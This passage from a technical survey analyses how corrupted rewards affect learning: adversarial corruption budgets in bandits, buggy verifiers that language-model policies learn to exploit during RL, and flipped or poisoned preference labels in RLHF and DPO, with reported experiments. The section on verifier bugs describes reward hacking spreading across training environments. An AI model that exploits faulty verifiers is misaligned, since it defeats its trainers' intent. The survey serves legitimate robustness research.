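In the clean world, the learner loses 0.5 each time it tries option 2, so it can try it at most 2,000 times on average. It receives the same data in the corrupted world, so it behaves the same way. A strong adversary only has to alter the rewards of those tries, which uses about 2,000 units of its budget. The learner takes the wrong option in the other 998,000 rounds and loses about 499,000.

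Against a weak adversary, the learner can spread its tries of option 2 at random over the run. To hide the option throughout, the adversary would have to alter its reward in every round, which would take a million units of corruption. The guarantee of $\sqrt T+C$ then allows a loss of 499,000. The same attack counts as 2,000 units of corruption under one definition and 1,000,000 under the other.

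Against a strong adversary, a designer who doesn't know $C$ can choose a tolerance $\bar C$ and run the algorithm as if that were the budget. He et al. show that the regret is about $d\sqrt T+d\bar C$ if the true budget is no larger than $\bar C$, and may be linear in $T$ if it is larger. A tolerance of $\sqrt T$ adds little regret when there is no corruption. A higher tolerance protects against more corruption but makes the learner keep testing options that look bad. For a million rounds and $d$ near 1, raising the tolerance from $\sqrt T$, or 1,000, to $T^{0.75}$, about 32,000, raises the bound on regret without corruption from about 0.2 percent per round to about 3 percent.

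This table summarises the guarantees, without factors for problem size.

| | $C$ known | $C$ unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary commits before the action | $\sqrt T+C$ | $\sqrt T+C$ |
| Adversary sees the action | $\sqrt T+C$ | $\sqrt T$ for $C$ up to about $\sqrt T$, possibly linear beyond that |

Some papers give a regret bound of $\sqrt T+C^2$ for the last case. Chen and colleagues prove one for an adversary that sees the learner's policy and actions, and Wei and colleagues remark that the square is unavoidable there. No smaller power of $C$ would work in a bound of this form that covers all budgets, because the regret can reach order $T$ when $C$ is about $\sqrt T$. But the square is not needed for smaller budgets, since the regret of He and colleagues' algorithm stays near $d\sqrt T$ for every budget up to $\sqrt T$.

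The lower bound also depends on how the learner gets its information. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (Zuo, 2023) studies a learner that guesses the value of an unknown function and is told only whether each guess is too high or too low. The adversary sees the guess and may flip up to $C$ of these answers. Even though the learner does not know $C$, its regret for a function of one variable is only of order $C\log T$. Uncorrupted answers contain no noise, and the learner checks its current range of possible values each time it narrows the search, so a false belief lasts only as long as the adversary keeps flipping answers. In the two-option example, the false belief persists without further corruption because it stops the learner from gathering the evidence against it.

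### What a budget means over a long run

The guarantee $\sqrt T+C$ is useful only if $C$ grows more slowly than $T$. The table shows this guarantee divided by $T$, which gives the average loss per episode, as a percentage of the largest possible reward and ignoring constants.

| Episodes | $C=1{,}000$ | $C=$ 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| $10^8$ | 0.011% | 1.01% |
| $10^{10}$ | 0.001% | 1.001% |

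As training continues, the average loss approaches zero if the corruption budget is fixed, but levels off at 1 percent if 1 percent of episodes are corrupted.

The factors for dimension and horizon can make this much worse. In Ye and colleagues' setting, with $d=10$ and $H=5$, the corruption term is 50 times larger, so the bound allows a loss of about 50 percent per episode. If $dH$ reaches 100, it allows the learner to lose everything. The matching lower bound has a much smaller constant and gives a loss of about 0.4 percent for the same values of $d$ and $H$. The theory therefore shows that a constant share of corruption can cause a constant loss, but the bounds leave a wide range for its size.

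### A bug that stays in the environment

Language models now often train on large collections of environments, each with its own tasks and verifier. Suppose 1 percent of these environments have a verifier with a bug that makes it accept a certain wrong response, and each environment comes up equally often. A run of a million episodes then includes 10,000 in environments with faulty verifiers.

Unlike an adversary, the bug does not adapt to the learner, and nobody placed it to do the most damage. But there is no limit on the total corruption it can cause. In the attack on active arm elimination, the adversary stopped after 285 units of corruption, and a robust learner could outlast it by collecting more data. Collecting more data from a flawed environment does not help in the same way, because the new data contains the same error.

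The amount of corruption the learner receives also depends on what it has learned. If the policy keeps producing the wrong response once in 1,000 tries, it triggers the bug about 10 times in the run. But the reward it gets each time makes the response more likely. If it uses the exploit every time by the middle of the run, the second half contains 5,000 corrupted rewards, and the total grows in proportion to $T$ from then on. The strong-adversary theory counts only received rewards, so designers using it cannot determine the budget from the environments before training. Under the weak adversary's definition, the bug counts toward the budget in all 10,000 episodes even if the policy never finds it, so $C$ is 1 percent of $T$ from the start.

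A tolerance of $\sqrt T$ would only delay the problem. With a million episodes, the tolerance is 1,000, and a policy that always uses the exploit exceeds that after 100,000 episodes. The closest match in this literature is *misspecification*, in which every reward may be off by up to $\varepsilon$ in every round. He et al. treat it as corruption with $C=\varepsilon T$, which adds $d\varepsilon T$ to their regret bound. The best bound for linear bandits adds $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon T$. In both cases, the loss per round does not shrink with further training.

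The relevant quantity is the share of episodes in which the policy receives a corrupted reward, and these results do not give a number of exploitable environments that training can tolerate. A hundred flawed environments make up 1 percent of a collection of 10,000 but 10 percent of a collection of 1,000, and many of them may contain bugs that the policy never finds. If learning in one environment had no effect on behaviour in the others, flawed environments that made up 1 percent of episodes could reduce the reward by at most 1 percent. But a language model uses the same parameters everywhere, so an exploit learned in one environment may spread to others, or correct feedback elsewhere may discourage it. The factor of $d$ in the bounds allows for errors that spread but does not predict whether they will, so experiments are needed to measure how much damage lasting verifier bugs do.

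The guarantees also depend on the algorithm continuing to test options that look bad and limiting the influence of unusual observations. GRPO does neither. Once every response in a group uses the same exploit, every advantage is zero, so training in that environment stops strengthening the exploit but doesn't weaken it either. Regret also treats a point of reward lost to an exploit the same as a point lost to an ordinary mistake, although designers may worry much more about the exploit.

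Designers can restore the theory's conditions by finding and removing bugs during training. If there are 100 flawed environments and each is repaired or withdrawn after 100 exploits, the policy receives at most 10,000 corrupted rewards, however long training continues. The corruption term is still 1 percent over a million episodes but falls to 0.01 percent over a hundred million. Designers need a way to detect exploits without relying on the faulty verifier, and they must remove bugs faster than new environments introduce them.

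## Corrupted preference comparisons in training from human feedback

Many tasks, such as giving advice or writing summaries, have no verifier. For these tasks, designers often ask people which of two responses is better, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns their choices into a reward. Some recorded choices are wrong, because annotators make mistakes or because someone wants to mislead the model.

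### From choices to a reward

The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r$ is the true reward, a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ with probability

$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a labeler prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards. It is 50 percent when the rewards are equal, 88 percent when the first response's reward is higher by 2, and 98 percent when it is higher by 4. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, then trains the policy on that model's scores.

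Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the choices without training a separate reward model. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ plus a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. The constant cancels in the difference between two rewards, so the choice probabilities can be written in terms of the policy. In both methods, the loss for each pair is $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the fitted reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

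The errors here are in a dataset that people finished labelling before training began. The stored labels stay the same as the policy changes, whereas a verifier's error rates can change with it. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68 percent of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one. But the learner can't have a stored pair relabelled, and more passes over the data repeat the same mistakes. In RLHF, the fitted reward model then supplies rewards during training, and the policy can over-optimise it.

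### A loss that corrects for random flips

Suppose each label is reversed with probability $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$, regardless of the prompt and the responses. Take three responses with true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and let $\varepsilon=0.3$. The first beats the second in 65% of the recorded choices instead of 88%, which looks like a reward gap of 0.63. The first beats the third in 69% instead of 98%, which looks like a gap of 0.81. The second and third also appear 0.63 apart, so the gap between the first and third should be 1.26, not 0.81. No set of rewards fits all three comparisons, so the reward model would be distorted even with unlimited data.

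Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this bias with a weighted sum of two losses, $a\,\ell(z)$ for the recorded order and $b\,\ell(-z)$ for the reverse. The sum should equal the loss on the true label on average. This leads to the same two equations as the surrogate reward for a verifier with both error rates equal to $\varepsilon$, so the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

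At $\varepsilon=0.3$ the weights are 1.75 and −0.75. An older heuristic, conservative DPO, adds $\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)$ instead of subtracting it. Adding this term makes the model less confident but leaves the loss biased.

Because $\ell(z)-\ell(-z)=-z$, the corrected loss also equals

$$\ell(z)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z.$$

This loss is the ordinary loss plus a term that pushes the model with constant strength towards the labelled preference, even on flipped pairs. The push helps only because correct labels outnumber flipped ones and the model has to treat similar pairs alike. A network that could fit every pair separately would lower this loss without limit by making $z$ ever larger on all pairs, including the flipped ones. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out by assuming bounded parameters.

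For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, up to normalisation, they prove that the error in the fitted parameters after $n$ comparisons is of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

| Flip rate | Multiplier on the error bound | Multiplier on the comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 40% | 5 | 25 |
| 45% | 10 | 100 |

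The bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward gap the model can express, because when people almost always prefer one response, their choices reveal little about how much better it is. In the version of the bound in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025), this factor is about 150 for gaps of up to 5. The paper also improves the guarantee for the final policy. Unless the data cover every feature direction, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on lost reward shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, so a hundred times as much data reduces it to about a third. Zhou and colleagues prove a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for the same method, so the same increase in data reduces the bound to a tenth.

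Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They labelled 10,000 pairs with a sentiment classifier that served as the true reward, then flipped 40 percent of the labels. After 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each, the average true reward was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for the corrected loss, which matched DPO on clean labels. With a separate reward model and PPO, the correction raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94. The conditions were favourable because the researchers knew the flip rate, had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards, and trained for fewer than two passes over the data, which left little time to memorise wrong labels.

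### Corruption that more data cannot remove

A larger dataset reduces the harm from random flips, but not the harm from an adversary who can choose which entries to alter. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves the adversarial case for learning from a fixed set of recorded rewards, where $\varepsilon$ is now the share of entries that the adversary may change.

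Suppose a learner has 10,000 recorded rewards of 0 or 1, spread evenly over 20 options, and an adversary can alter a fraction $\varepsilon$ = 1 percent of them. Option B is known to pay 1 half the time, and 300 of option A's 500 recorded rewards are 1. The data may be clean, in which case A is better than B by 0.1. Or only 200 of A's rewards may have been 1 before the adversary used all 100 alterations to turn zeros into ones, in which case A is worse by 0.1. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so it loses 0.1 in one of them. Ten times as much data doesn't help, because A then has 5,000 trials but the adversary has 1,000 alterations.

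In general, the least-sampled of $d$ options accounts for at most $1/d$ of the data. An adversary who spends everything there can corrupt a share $d\varepsilon$ of its readings. Over tasks of $H$ steps, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below order

$$d\,H\,\varepsilon.$$

The bound holds even if the learner decides in advance how to divide the data among the options, and even if the adversary alters only rewards. When $d$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$, the learner can lose everything. The error in estimating a single average under the same corruption does not depend on dimension in this way. The factor of $d$ appears because the learner must estimate $d$ averages and the adversary needs to corrupt only one of them.

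The harm the adversary does therefore depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent each option or feature direction. Zhang and colleagues measure coverage with $\xi$, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over feature vectors $\phi$. In the example, $\xi=1/20$. Their algorithm has a loss of order $\varepsilon/\xi$, apart from factors for the horizon and a term that vanishes with more data. With features of length at most 1, $\xi$ cannot exceed $1/d$, so $\varepsilon/\xi$ is at least $d\varepsilon$, which matches the lower bound's dependence on $d$ and $\varepsilon$. If $\xi$ is below $\varepsilon$, the guarantee is empty, because the adversary could rewrite all the data about some direction.

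A weaker requirement is that the data cover the behaviour of a target policy, rather than every direction. Coverage is measured by the ratio between how often the policy picks an option and how often that option appears in the data. If the policy always picks an option that makes up 5 percent of the data, the ratio is 20. A learner that lowers its estimates where it has little data can then compete with the target policy, but its loss grows with $\sqrt\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$, and it has to know $\varepsilon$.

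Zhang and colleagues prove that this knowledge is necessary when coverage is incomplete. Suppose 1 percent of the data concern option A and all of those readings are 1, while option B averages 0.5. A learner that performs well on clean data has to choose A. If an adversary faked all of A's readings and A is actually worth 0, the learner loses 0.5. An online learner could try A again, which would force the adversary to corrupt more readings. Ye and colleagues also find, for more general models of the environment, that the unavoidable loss from corruption is inversely proportional to coverage.

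### Altered comparisons, offline and online

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, carry this theory over to preferences. Each data point is a pair of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) with a label, and an adversary may alter the labels or the features of a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs. The method has three steps:

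1. Fit a reward function, set aside the share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons that fit it worst, refit on the rest, and repeat until the fit stops improving.
2. Collect all the reward functions that explain the data nearly as well.
3. Choose a policy that does well under the least favourable of them.

If the data cover every direction, the first step is enough, and an existing robust algorithm can find the policy. The loss is then proportional to $\varepsilon$ up to a factor of $e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$, so at 1 percent corruption the term is about 0.09. If the data cover only what a target policy does, the loss grows like $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, which is 0.32 at the same corruption level. A different coverage condition, neither stronger nor weaker than that one, allows $\sqrt\varepsilon$, or 0.10. The factors for dimension and horizon can outweigh these terms. In the last case the dimension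 contributes $d^{3/2}$, so with 100 features and one step the bound is about 100, although no reward in the model can exceed 10.

When the adversary can alter only labels, Zhou and colleagues improve Mandal and colleagues' $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ bound to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and to $\varepsilon/\xi$ when the data cover every direction. They conjecture that $\varepsilon/\xi$ is the best possible. They also report that Mandal and colleagues' proof mistakenly omitted a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap. The July 2026 version of Mandal and colleagues' paper contains such a factor.

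Zhou and colleagues find that RLHF with a pessimistic choice of policy needs data that cover one good policy, while their guarantee for DPO needs data that cover every policy it might output, because DPO does not track uncertainty. They also find that the correction for random flips can amplify an attack. If annotators reverse 30 percent of their answers at random to protect their privacy, and an adversary then alters some of the results, the corrected loss multiplies the bound on the adversary's effect by 2.5. This does not happen if the adversary alters the answers before the random flips.

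In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two responses in each round and sees which one a person prefers. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) let an adversary who sees the pair and the true answer reverse up to $C$ answers. When $C$ is known, they prove a regret bound of about $d\sqrt T+dC$ for $d$ features and $T$ rounds, multiplied by a factor that depends on how steeply choice probabilities respond to reward gaps. They also prove that no algorithm does better in general. When $C is unknown, the learner faces the same trade-off as in ordinary bandits with such an adversary.

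The corruption term divided by $T$ is $d$ times the share of reversed answers, which has the same form as the offline lower bound. The online result needs no coverage assumption because the learner chooses which responses to compare. For the Bradley–Terry model, Di and colleagues remove the exponential dependence on reward size from the $\sqrt T$ term. The dependence remains in the corruption term because the adversary can wait for pairs in which one response has a much higher reward than the other, where a reversed answer misleads the learner most.

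### How many real comparisons are wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 percent of the human labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, are noisy. It estimates 6 percent for UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled, and 1.4 percent for PKU-SafeRLHF, which has both human and model labels. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite figures of 25 to 30 percent for HH-RLHF. If all of this noise were random label flips, then at 39 percent the corrected loss would need about 20 times as many comparisons as with clean labels, and at 25 percent it would need 4 times as many.

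These figures depend on what counts as an error. If 70 percent of annotators prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry model can explain the split with a reward gap of 0.85 and no corruption. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) assumes that the truly better response always wins, so the same split means a flip rate of 30 percent. The annotators' choices alone cannot show which interpretation is right. If the first is, the responses are close in quality, and correcting for flips would exaggerate the difference between them.

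### Training on flipped labels

Im and Li trained Llama models on Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain statements that express or reject a particular attitude. They flipped between 0 and 50 percent of the labels, in steps of 5 percentage points, and trained with DPO and two related losses. They tested whether the models ranked the right answer higher on new statements and averaged the results over 10 runs.

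When half the labels are flipped, they carry no information and accuracy falls to chance. On statements about willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between agents who cannot communicate), accuracy held up to high flip rates and then fell quickly. On statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, it soon began to decline steadily. Robustness was greater where the two kinds of statement in a dataset lay farther apart in the model's last layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the distance between their averages was 18.3 for the first dataset and 5.1 for the second. The instruction-tuned version had larger distances and was more robust, while Llama-3.2-3B had smaller distances and was less robust.

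The theory behind the experiment predicts this result. If the two kinds of statement form tight, well-separated clusters, ordinary training keeps the error near zero until the flip rate is close to one half. For looser clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, the same factor as in Chowdhury and colleagues' bound. Designers whose model already represents a distinction clearly may gain little from a corrected loss. But the experiment used random flips, and ranking answers to short statements is much easier than writing good responses.

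Im and Li expect their theorem to hold for errors that vary from pair to pair, with the average rate in place of $\varepsilon$. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) suggests that it also matters which pairs are mislabeled. Li, Kethireddy and Das trained simulated robots, not language models, on comparisons between short clips of movement. They kept the share of flipped labels the same and varied which pairs had their labels flipped. Each figure in the table is the average return over five runs with 30 percent of labels flipped. All runs used RIME, a method that filters out or reverses labels that are implausible under its reward model.

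| Pairs with flipped labels | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Most similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Large difference in joint torques | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Reward model least certain | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar movements and uncertain model | 369 | 295 | 156 |

The standard deviation between runs ranged from about 70 to 228 points, so many of these differences could be chance. The fall from 473 to 182 on HalfCheetah is too large to be chance, and at 40 percent the corresponding returns were 309 and 2. Flips near the reward model's decision boundary are hard to filter out because the model scores the two options almost equally there. On Walker, random flips did more harm than most of the targeted ones. The filter often did not help. Across noise types and rates on HalfCheetah, one of three methods without a filter beat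 RIME 94 percent of the time.

Errors on similar pairs can also do little harm, because confusing two almost equal clips lowers the reward only slightly. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to judge images of a balancing pole. It was wrong on 46 percent of pairs, mostly near-identical ones, yet the policy trained on its judgments scored −201, compared with −2,237 for random flips at the same rate. The 32-billion-parameter version was wrong on 7 percent of pairs, and its errors led to a worse score than random flips did, −158 compared with −22. That comparison comes from a single run.

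*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) extends the DPO loss to errors of this kind. It replaces the single flip rate with a flip probability for each pair, which a classifier predicts from features of the responses. However, biases are hard to distinguish from preferences. If annotators favour long responses, the classifier can use length to predict flips, or the reward model can reward length, and both fit the data. The designers therefore have to decide which features to treat as biases and which as preferences.

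### Whether the assumptions fit a language model

Nearly all of these guarantees assume that reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest treating the activations that enter a language model's last layer as the features, so that only that layer's weights are unknown. However, training usually changes all the layers, which changes the features too. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound for general neural networks allows for this, but it contains a term that does not vanish however many comparisons there are. Mandal and colleagues' methods for partial coverage rely on the best achievable reward being a convex function of the reward parameters, which holds in their linear setting. Mandal and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

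The lower bound's dependence on dimension also suits language models poorly. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features in its last layer, so $d\varepsilon$ reaches 1 when an adversary controls one comparison in 4,096. Im and Li's models learned well with a far larger share of labels flipped. Their flips were random, while the lower bound concerns the worst placement, so the results don't conflict. But they also found that activations for statements of the same kind point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to their mean. A few directions contain most of the information relevant to such a task, so 4,096 greatly overstates the number of separate quantities the model has to learn.

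The same concentration reduces coverage. If the data vary mainly along a few directions, $\xi$ is close to zero and a guarantee of order $\varepsilon/\xi$ is vacuous. Coverage of a single good policy is more plausible, because the pairs usually come from the model that training starts from, and a good policy mostly resembles it. But optimisation weakens this coverage too, because a policy that moves towards high fitted rewards produces responses unlike any that people compared. The scores of those responses may depend on a few wrong labels, or on no labels at all. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's current responses would restore coverage and bring training closer to the dueling bandit, but it would also let anyone who wants to mislead the model adapt to what it has learned.

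## Random verifier errors in language-model reinforcement learning

Designers don't need human comparisons when a program can check the answers. If the verifier's errors are random, correct responses receive $J$ more reward on average than incorrect ones. Rad and colleagues analyze how this gap affects a model over a whole training run.

### The share of wrong responses over time

Consider one prompt, and let $w$ be the probability that the model answers it wrongly. Suppose that a single adjustable number $z$ sets this probability, with $w=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The effect of GRPO on $w$ follows in four steps:

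1. The verifier accepts a share $q=1-\mathrm{FNR}-Jw$ of all responses, so the observed rewards have a standard deviation of $\hat\sigma(w)=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$.
2. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so the average advantage of a right response exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\hat\sigma(w)$.
3. A small increase in $z$ raises the log-probability of a wrong response at the rate $1-w$ and lowers that of a right response at the rate $w$. Averaged over both kinds of response, the policy gradient therefore moves $z$ in proportion to $-w(1-w)J/\hat\sigma(w)$.
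4. Each unit of change in $z$ changes $w$ by $w(1-w)$.

With a learning rate of $\eta$, the result is

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\hat\sigma(w)}\,\big[w(1-w)\big]^2.$$

The equation treats training as continuous and the groups of responses as very large. Apart from $J$ and the minus sign, everything on the right is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction of learning:

- If $J>0$, wrong responses die out from any starting point where the model sometimes answers correctly.
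- If $J=0$, the average change is zero. The model still drifts at random, because a group of eight or sixteen responses never matches the averages exactly.
- If $J<0$, wrong responses take over.

The same rule holds when there are several kinds of right and wrong responses. With $J>0$, the initially most common kind of right response eventually displaces the other right ones. A model that solves an equation by factoring 60 percent of the time and by the quadratic formula 40 percent of the time would end up always factoring, with or without noise. The remaining wrong responses spread evenly across their types.

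Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive $J$ as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows training but does not change where it ends. They estimate that training slows by a factor of $1/J$, so training with a verifier with $J=0.5$ would take about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

### Why the slowdown is usually more than $1/J$

The estimate of $1/J$ leaves out the standard deviation $\hat\sigma(w)$, which also depends on the noise. False negatives keep it from shrinking to zero as the model improves, so the last few mistakes lose the extra weight that GRPO normally gives them. The table compares learning speed under a perfect verifier with learning speed when both error rates are 0.25 ($J=0.5$).

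| Share of wrong responses | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 3.1 times |
| 1% | 8.8 times |
| 0.1% | 27 times |

The slowdown equals $1/J$ only in the first row. False negatives also change the shape of the learning curve. Late in training, the share of wrong responses is approximately

$$w\approx\frac{4}{\eta^2t^2}\ \text{ with a perfect verifier},\qquad w\approx\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{FNR}(1-\mathrm{FNR})}}{\eta J\,t}\ \text{ with false negatives}.$$

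If the verifier makes only false positives, the first form still applies, divided by $J$. The next table shows how long training takes to reduce the share of wrong responses to 0.1 percent, calculated from these formulas with a learning rate of 1.

| FPR | FNR | $J$ | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 89 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 870 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 |

The three noisy verifiers have the same $J$, but one requires 1.4 times as much training as a perfect verifier and another requires 16 times as much. "Rate, not fate" is therefore true of the limit but can be misleading when the training budget is fixed. After 100 time units, about 0.04 percent of responses are wrong with a perfect verifier, compared with about 0.9 percent when both error rates are 0.25.

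Noise also slows the start of learning on hard prompts. With both error rates at 0.25, the slowdown is the same at 1 percent success as at 99 percent. Raising success from 1 to 50 percent takes about 20 time units with a perfect verifier and about 96 with the noisy one. If the model never answers correctly, $w$ is exactly 1 and the equation predicts no change, however good the verifier is. Random false positives will favour some wrong responses over others by chance, but they cannot produce a correct response.

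A KL penalty changes where training ends as well as how fast it gets there, because training settles where the pull towards the reference model balances the reward. Suppose the reference model is wrong half the time, the learning rate is 1 and the penalty strength is 0.01. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the share of wrong answers, $w$, then settles at 0.3 percent with a perfect verifier and at 3.1 percent with both error rates at 0.25. If $J=0$, it returns to 50 percent, and if $J<0$, it settles between 50 and 100 percent.

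These figures probably overstate the effect of a weak penalty. The penalty term contains the factor $w(1-w)$ once, while the reward term contains it twice, so the penalty outweighs the reward as $w$ becomes small. An ordinary gradient step on the penalty would also contain the factor twice. Both end points would then be too close to zero to tell apart, which agrees with El Mansouri and colleagues' formula at the same penalty strength.

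### Random flips in a coding task

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems, with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. Unit tests checked each program, and the researchers then flipped the pass-or-fail results at random, independently for each response. Training lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes over the problems. The table shows the share of 594 validation problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent.

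| $J$ | FPR | FNR | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning matches the sign of $J$ throughout. For positive $J$, the gain is roughly proportional to $J$. The model achieved 73 percent of the gain from clean training at $J=0.7$, and 40 and 23 percent in the two runs at $J=0.3$. The experiment doesn't test whether noisy training would eventually catch up with clean training, because every run stopped after the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues remain agnostic about the final outcome.

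At $J=0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues present this as support for their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the reverse, since only false negatives turn $1/t^2$ into $1/t$. The formulas don't apply to a model that solves 13 percent of problems, but the full equation does, and it predicts the observed order. For a problem that the model solves 13 percent of the time, the standard deviation of the observed rewards is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so learning should be about 2.3 times as fast with false negatives. In groups of eight, the ratio falls to about 1.25, because a verifier that rejects 70 percent of right responses accepts none of the responses in 73 percent of such groups. False positives are therefore worse early in training, when the model solves few problems, and false negatives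 are worse late in training.

The collapse at $J=-0.1$ is much faster than the equation predicts. At 13 percent success, the downward push should be less than a third as strong as the upward push with $J=0.3$ and only false positives. The model gained 1.8 points from that upward push, so here it should have lost about half a point, but it lost nearly everything. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer responses, which ran past the length limit and automatically received a reward of zero. This would add false negatives and make $J$ still more negative. The collapse may also have been faster because failure generalises more easily than success. A single bad habit, such as leaving programs unfinished, makes the model fail every problem, whereas each problem needs its own solution. The equation describes one prompt at a time, so it leaves out this transfer.

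### Flipped questions in mathematics

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO, with four sampled answers per question and no KL penalty. They flipped the rewards for all answers to randomly chosen questions, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong answers earned 1.

The 7B model started at about 5 percent on MATH-500. Its best score during training was 75.85 percent with correct rewards and 72.02 percent when noise flipped the rewards for 40 percent of the questions. At 50 percent, where $J=0$, training collapsed. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B also tolerated 40 percent, but it learned noticeably more slowly than the 7B model when rewards were noisy. Scores on two harder tests fluctuated so much that the 7B model's best result came with rewards flipped for 20 percent of the questions.

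Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the Qwen models even with correct rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell to zero when noise flipped the rewards for 30 percent of the questions. As Gupta and Joshi point out, $J$ is still 0.4 at that level, which should only slow learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning ability.

The training algorithm may also have contributed. PPO compares each reward with a prediction from a second network, whereas GRPO compares the rewards of answers to the same question. If a model answers 5 percent of questions correctly, all four of its answers to a question are wrong 81 percent of the time. When all four are wrong, GRPO gives them an advantage of zero whether or not noise flips the question's rewards, because the four rewards stay equal. In PPO, a flip gives all four wrong answers a reward of 1, far above the prediction, and training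 makes them more likely. These updates cancel on average over many questions, but a weak model receives many of them and little useful feedback in between. An equation for the average change cannot predict whether training fails as a result.

Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B without checking its answers. The model earned a reward of 0.025 for each of 40 phrases it used, such as "we know that" or "let me check", with a penalty for repetition. Its MATH-500 score peaked at 70.21 percent, then declined because its reasoning became too long to finish. Since a reward with no information about correctness brought the model to within two points of its score with 40 percent flips, that earlier result is weaker evidence that training can extract a signal from heavy noise.

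### Flipping a whole group or single responses

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared different ways of distributing the same amount of noise. They used GRPO to train models on 374 short Python problems from a dataset called MBPP, with 16 responses per problem and no KL penalty. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. The noise took four forms:

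- It flipped each test result separately.
- It flipped all three results for a single response.
- It flipped one test's result for all 16 responses.
- It flipped every result for the whole group.

A response without a properly marked code block received a reward of −0.25, which the noise never changed. The next table shows the best score on 90 validation problems with 10 percent noise. Most of the results with noise come from one or two runs, but the whole-group results come from three runs for GLM4 9B and six for Qwen3 8B.

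| What the noise flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| The whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test across the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Single responses | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Noise shared by the whole group cost between 0.5 and 1.4 points, and noise that hit responses separately cost between 3.0 and 4.6.

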